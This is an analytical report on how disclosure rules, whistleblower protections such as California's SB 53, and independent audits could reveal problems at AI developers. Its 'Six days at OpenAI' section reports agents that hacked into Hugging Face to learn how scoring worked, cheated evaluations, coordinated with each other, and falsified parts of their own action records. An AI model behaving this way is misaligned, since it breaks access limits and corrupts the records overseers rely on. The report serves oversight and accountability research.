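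The FAA also waives penalties for airlines that disclose their own violations, but disclosure may not protect passengers if the regulator doesn't enforce its rules. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for cracks. It should have grounded the planes until it had inspected them, but an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them, and they made more than 1,400 further flights. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

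### Hospitals and factories

Hospitals offer some evidence on the fear that disclosure leads to lawsuits. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors, apologising, and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the years before and after, and found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, while lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. Spending on compensation and lawyers also fell.

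Malpractice claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the programme may not have caused the whole decline. A later study by Kachalia and colleagues (2018) had a better design because it compared Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with hospitals that hadn't. Claims and legal costs improved at some of the hospitals with programmes and didn't get worse at any of them.

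So admitting a mistake may add less to a company's damages than its lawyers expect, perhaps because some patients sue mainly to find out what happened. But the Michigan hospitals insured themselves and usually took responsibility for their doctors' mistakes, so one organisation could decide to disclose and pay. After an AI accident, the developer, the deployer and their insurers might each prefer to blame the others. A hospital error also usually harms one patient, whereas a fault in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims.

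The closest match to Kaplow and Shavell's scheme is the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, which dates from 1995. If a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly, the agency can waive the punitive part of the fine, though it may still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule. Violations don't qualify if they caused serious harm or were found through monitoring the law already required.

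Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared facilities that had reported themselves with similar ones that hadn't. Those that had reported later complied better and improved their environmental performance, and regulators inspected them less. But they chose to report, so some may already have decided to clean up. In earlier work, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report after an inspection or when enforcement became stricter, as the theory predicts.

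But Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations companies disclosed under the policy were typically less serious than those the agency found itself, and many were failures to file or keep records. An AI regulator that offered a similar discount might receive many reports about late paperwork but few about models that deceive their supervisors.

### A safe harbour for AI

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a workshop where 22 experts in areas such as AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling suggested safe harbours for AI companies. They have a practical interest in the idea because they want to estimate how likely AI disasters are. Nuclear engineers can break an accident down into smaller failures and estimate the chance of each one, but AI researchers can't yet list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail, so they need test results and incident reports to correct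 their estimates.

The older schemes suggest some terms for such a promise. It should cover near misses, because people in aviation learn most from those and SB 53 mostly leaves them out. It should require a prompt, complete report and a real attempt to fix the problem, and exclude deliberate violations. Southwest's case suggests that more than one official should see each report.

It is harder to decide whether to protect findings from tests that the law already requires. The Environmental Protection Agency doesn't protect them, which is reasonable because the company had to run those tests anyway. But if an AI law did the same, a developer would have more to fear from a thorough required test than from a token one. Protecting these findings might therefore be justified, despite its drawbacks, until regulators can tell thorough tests from token ones.

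### How employees change the sum

In the earlier example, the company stayed silent because its chance of being caught was only 10%. If there is also a 25% chance that an employee will tell the authorities, the company's chance of being caught rises to 32.5%, and silence costs it an average of $325,000 in fines. That is more than the $300,000 in extra damages from reporting, so the company would now report if the government waived its penalty. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore lead companies, as well as employees, to report.

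An employee who speaks up personally bears most of the losses that follow. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity in the company unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation. Staff also weren't allowed to reveal the agreement.

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no general US federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation, although some industries, such as railways, have their own laws. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of this gap by protecting employees and contractors who report security flaws in AI systems or serious dangers to the public. If it doesn't pass before the next Congress begins in January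 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Whom SB 53 protects

One of California's two kinds of whistleblower protection covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or to a manager. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has happened. SB 53 made it illegal for large developers to ignore their safety frameworks or make misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so employees can now report those things too. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI considers this expansion the law's main success.

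A smaller group may also report a danger that breaks no law. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They might be only part of the safety team or include everyone who works on information security, and a court may have to decide. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, for which the act's threshold is more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. New York's law covers a danger to even one person.

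Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. They must send monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern and tell the board about these concerns every quarter.

SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators or contractors, whom developers often hire to test models. Unlike the EU's whistleblower directive, it doesn't protect whistleblowers' relatives either. That matters around San Francisco, where, as LawAI points out, both members of a couple often work in AI. The maximum fine for retaliating against an employee is $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of the act.

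Employees can also sue, and once they show that their report played a part in the punishment, the employer has to justify what it did. But lawyers disagree about whether employees could win damages, so someone deciding whether to report can't count on them. LawAI expects damages to be available, while Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and predicts expensive litigation over the question.

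The San Francisco Public Press judges the law more harshly. It reports that amendments in early September 2025 removed contractors, board members and most staff from the definition of a whistleblower, and that the amended law protects almost nobody until harm has happened. This is largely right about dangers that break no law, but it understates the protection all employees have when they report violations. The amendments followed pressure from AI companies. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the paper that companies worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that overly broad protection would invite unfair use.

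That worry has some basis, since a disgruntled employee could take valuable secrets to the press and call it whistleblowing. But it is a weak reason to exclude contractors who go to the Attorney General, because the law protects reports to officials and managers, who can keep secrets. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* objects instead that the law relies too heavily on individuals. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report a danger they foresee from a catastrophic risk, so reporting it is left to employees, who may lose their jobs.

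### Paying people to speak

Some US laws reward whistleblowers as well as protecting them. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government usually receives 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% when its penalties exceed $1 million.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The government is a major customer in health care and the False Claims Act often applies there, but the industry may differ in other ways too. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had had their responsibilities changed.

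Rewards of this kind would do little under California's AI law because they are a share of the fine, which is capped at $1 million. Suppose an engineer who speaks up has a 40% chance of losing $3 million in future pay and shares, an expected loss of $1.2 million. A 30% share of the maximum fine is $300,000, and the state might never collect the fine. For the reward to cover the expected loss, the fine would have to be at least $4 million and certain to be collected. A legislature that wanted rewards to work for AI would need larger fines or a separate fund to pay the rewards.

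Offering whistleblowers a share of the fine also can't help when nobody has broken a law, because there is no fine. Fraud against the government is always illegal, but an AI model that tends to deceive its supervisors may be dangerous even if its developer is complying with the law.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly explain what the three had done.

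The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote separately that he had been told the reason was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

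Other accounts add details that each side could use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. The dismissals came after police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so OpenAI had other reasons to worry about its secrets. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Disappearing messages might hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

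SB 53 might not have helped them even if their account is entirely correct. The act protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators or nonprofit researchers. The three also don't appear to have said they were reporting a violation to an authority.

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin adds that the lawmakers' letter cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If that is accurate, the two employees weren't too frightened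 to speak, and the failure was that nobody acted on their warning.

The researchers fear that the dismissals have made their former colleagues less willing to speak. That is plausible whichever side is right about why the three were dismissed. Staff who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so cautious people may avoid them all. The effect on disclosure could be large. If ten employees know about a hazard and each independently has a 20% chance of raising it, the chance that at least one will is 89%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, that falls to 40%.

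But nobody has published a measurement of how OpenAI's staff reacted, and the people warning about fear are on one side of the dispute. We can't determine OpenAI's motive from the case either, because the evidence from its investigation isn't public. OpenAI could provide some evidence of the effect on staff by publishing how many cases employees flagged under its misalignment framework each month before and after October. A fall might mean that its models had behaved better rather than that staff had become afraid to report, so an anonymous staff survey by an outside body would be a useful check.

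## Can outside auditors find out the truth and report it?

Outside auditors can find things that a company wouldn't publish, but they report them more reliably when the company can't choose, pay or dismiss them. Auditors of AI companies also need the company's permission to see anything, so even those it doesn't pay have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

An audit adds to disclosure because the auditor can see what a company left out, such as the working attack that Marlow, the invented developer, could omit from its report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors, like those in finance, draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds material without good reason. Sceptical buyers draw similar conclusions in the theory of unraveling, but an auditor knows better what to ask for.

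The public then has to trust the auditor. Someone who reads a clean report can't easily tell whether the auditor found nothing, looked at very little or kept quiet about problems.

### Why an auditor might keep quiet

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $300,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep it as a client for another five years, for a total of $1.5 million. The auditor discovers that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run. If the developer would replace the auditor for reporting this, an honest report costs the auditor $1.5 million. If the auditor leaves the problem out, there is a 10% chance that somebody finds out and the auditor loses its other business, worth $5 million. The expected loss from leaving it out is only $500,000, so the auditor doesn't report it.

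Let V be the value of the client, q the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and L what the auditor then loses. Honesty pays only if

q × L > V.

A regulator can raise q by re-checking some of the auditor's work. It can also bring V close to zero by choosing the auditor itself, so that an honest report costs the auditor nothing. Researchers in India tried both measures.

### The experiment in Gujarat

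In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

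*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that hardly anyone trusted the results of pollution audits. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

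The researchers and the state's pollution regulator tested a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They applied it to about half of the plants, chosen at random, and left the rest under the old rules. Each chosen plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

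The colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit. The re-checks found that 59% were over it. More than half of the plants that passed their audits were therefore over the limit, even if every plant that failed was too. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks.

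Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the difference. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of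 the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, for example, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but auditors had already become more honest in the first year.

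A similar system would be harder to run for AI, because two competent teams might disagree about whether a model tends to deceive its users, whereas a second team can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later. Gujarat's regulator also acted on bad results, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits might change AI companies' behavior less if no regulator could impose comparable penalties.

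### When borrowers pay for their own grades

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest in a much richer market. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top grades to many securities built from risky mortgages, and those securities later collapsed.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the payments influenced the grades. Strobl and Xia compared grades for the same companies from two agencies, one that charged borrowers and one that charged investors. The grades differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades,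 so some staff apparently had a more accurate view of the products than the published grades reflected.

Charging investors for ratings can work for bonds because investors want to know what they could lose. It would work less well for AI risks that mostly threaten third parties, who are unlikely to subscribe to a rating. A levy on developers might suit AI better. Illinois already lets a state agency charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the state's AI law, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A legislature could use similar fees to pay auditors.

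### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public ...". They want auditors to examine the whole company, because auditors could miss problems elsewhere if they looked only at a sound product. A developer might control its public chatbot well but let staff use a riskier internal model, or leave the chatbot's weights easy to steal.

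Some audits can rule out much more than others, so the paper proposes four AI assurance levels.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can use | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, the model's written reasoning, a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, anything hidden | $300,000–600,000 |
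| 2, moderate | Months | Several systems with safeguards removed, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Any system, record or employee, including model weights | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections | New methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

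At the first level, the auditor relies largely on what the company tells it. At the second, it repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. Only the fourth level is meant to withstand a company determined to deceive the auditor, and it isn't feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

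Their rules on independence partly match Gujarat's. An auditor's pay should not depend on its findings, and lead auditors should own no shares in the company. Auditors should also avoid relying heavily on one client, though that is difficult when there are so few frontier developers. The paper calls for urgent research into alternatives to letting companies pay their auditors, and for an official body to oversee auditors, like the board that the United States set up for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Such a body might test an audit by having a second auditor repeat it, much as the engineering colleges did.

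A developer also needs a reason to accept a deep audit. Brundage and colleagues expect some business customers to prefer audited models, and insurers to offer better terms to firms that use them. They want governments to decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require audits of the AI systems that governments buy, especially for health and defence. These incentives would have little effect on a developer that only uses its models internally, so they also discuss requiring audits by law. They warn against giving companies broad immunity from lawsuits in exchange for a shallow audit.

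Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. They also know the practical obstacles better than most people.

### Letting outsiders in safely

Giving auditors more access can also increase the risk of leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after an evaluation has ended. It rates each risk for six kinds of access, from sending the model questions to inspecting its internals or training data. The project drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and was supported by Google.

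These ratings could help a developer match its precautions to the access it grants, instead of refusing access altogether. An evaluator who only sends questions can't copy the weights, though the answers might help someone imitate the model. An evaluator who works with the weights might have to work on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where "clean teams" study confidential information but take no part in decisions that it could improperly influence.

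Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train its model to pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that hide the questions from the developer and sensitive material from the evaluator. OpenMined has tried software for this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in real use.

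### Who checks AI companies now?

Outside evaluators mostly test particular models rather than audit whole companies. According to Hurel and colleagues, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own, METR measures how well models carry out substantial tasks, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In their tests, the institute and its US counterpart have found problems that developers fixed before release.

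Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts that they negotiate one by one. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. Sometimes the public doesn't learn who the evaluator was. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

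From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits that check whether a developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and assess its internal controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. An auditor with that access could have found out whether OpenAI had privately assigned the risk tiers that the Midas Project says were missing.

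But developers will hire their own auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, and will decide what to black out before the public and the state see the report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version, which would make it hard for officials to re-check an auditor's work. TechNet, an industry group, warned that private companies would have to make highly subjective judgements about safety without clear national standards, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

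Other governments may follow. A draft federal bill would have the US government license and oversee auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois requirement with the existing audit rules for online platforms in the EU's Digital Services Act.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents behaved. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

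The outside report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes its terms in detail. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation or how training had produced the behaviour. METR took no fee, which is its usual policy, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, roughly what Brundage and colleagues think a first-level audit would cost.

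Within those limits, the investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the internal model behind most of the attack, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

At first, OpenAI gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, it shared a broader set. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Without a check like this, an auditor can't tell whether a company has shared everything relevant or only what supports its account.

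The investigators found that many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake in a hacking test and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record, for example by appearing to run one command while it ran another. The falsified entries they found were all small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

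SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* notes that the outside report revealed details OpenAI had not presented earlier about how the agents communicated. It is harder to say how much the investigators added to OpenAI's final account, because OpenAI used their work in its own analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

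The transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, too much for three people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR did not catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that METR staff would have noticed.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but admits in a footnote that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of its drafting, editing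 and redaction decisions.

METR deserves credit for saying so. Its admission shows that refusing a fee doesn't reduce V to zero, because an evaluator that depends on access could still lose that access. OpenAI staff may also be more guarded with the next investigators, since one of the three safety researchers dismissed in October says he lost his job over his contact with METR.

The investigation was probably closest to the first level on Brundage and colleagues' scale. It examined one incident in depth, but it was short, and the investigators relied on OpenAI for their data.

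### What is a clean report worth?

A passed audit can make people less careful than they should be. Suppose 20% of developers have a serious hidden problem. A thorough audit finds it 80% of the time and a shallow one 10% of the time, and neither ever fails a sound developer. A developer that passes the thorough audit has about a 5% chance of having a hidden problem, compared with about 18% for one that passes the shallow audit, which is barely below the original 20%. A hospital that stopped doing its own tests because its supplier had passed the shallow audit could end up worse off than with no audit. Publishing the assurance level would help if the hospital knew what it meant.

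Audit results also go out of date, partly because developers replace their models so often. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if its developer relaxes a filter or connects it to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year and monitoring the fastest-changing ones automatically. But experts haven't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

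There is also no agreement on what auditors should measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that under OpenAI's proposals for regulation, policymakers would still have to build most of what the scheme needs, including ways to measure risk and institutions to assess developers. Developers can shop around for a lenient auditor if standards are loose, but rigid standards encourage them to concentrate on passing the test.

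Qualified auditors may be harder to find than money. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.025% of the revenue of a developer earning $20 billion. But auditors need rare expertise, and many people who have it own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics for the work and combining AI specialists with accounting and security firms. Recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit. Some auditors might also refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits they couldn't afford. The paper supports a limited safe harbour for auditors who follow good practice.

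Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed more permanent outside scrutiny. In June 2026, he called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* added that developers should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also called for evaluators inside the labs.

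An evaluator working on site could notice a new internal model or a weakened safeguard within days, rather than at the next yearly audit. Brundage and colleagues note that US regulators already use this approach for nuclear plants and the most important financial institutions.

Evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its views. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat experiment is somewhat reassuring, because the same audit firms became more honest when the rules on pay, assignment and re-checks changed. Evaluators inside an AI lab would likewise need an employer other than the lab, and the right to report to a regulator without the lab's approval. Otherwise, the lab could replace anyone who wrote an honest report, as the Gujarat plants once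 could.
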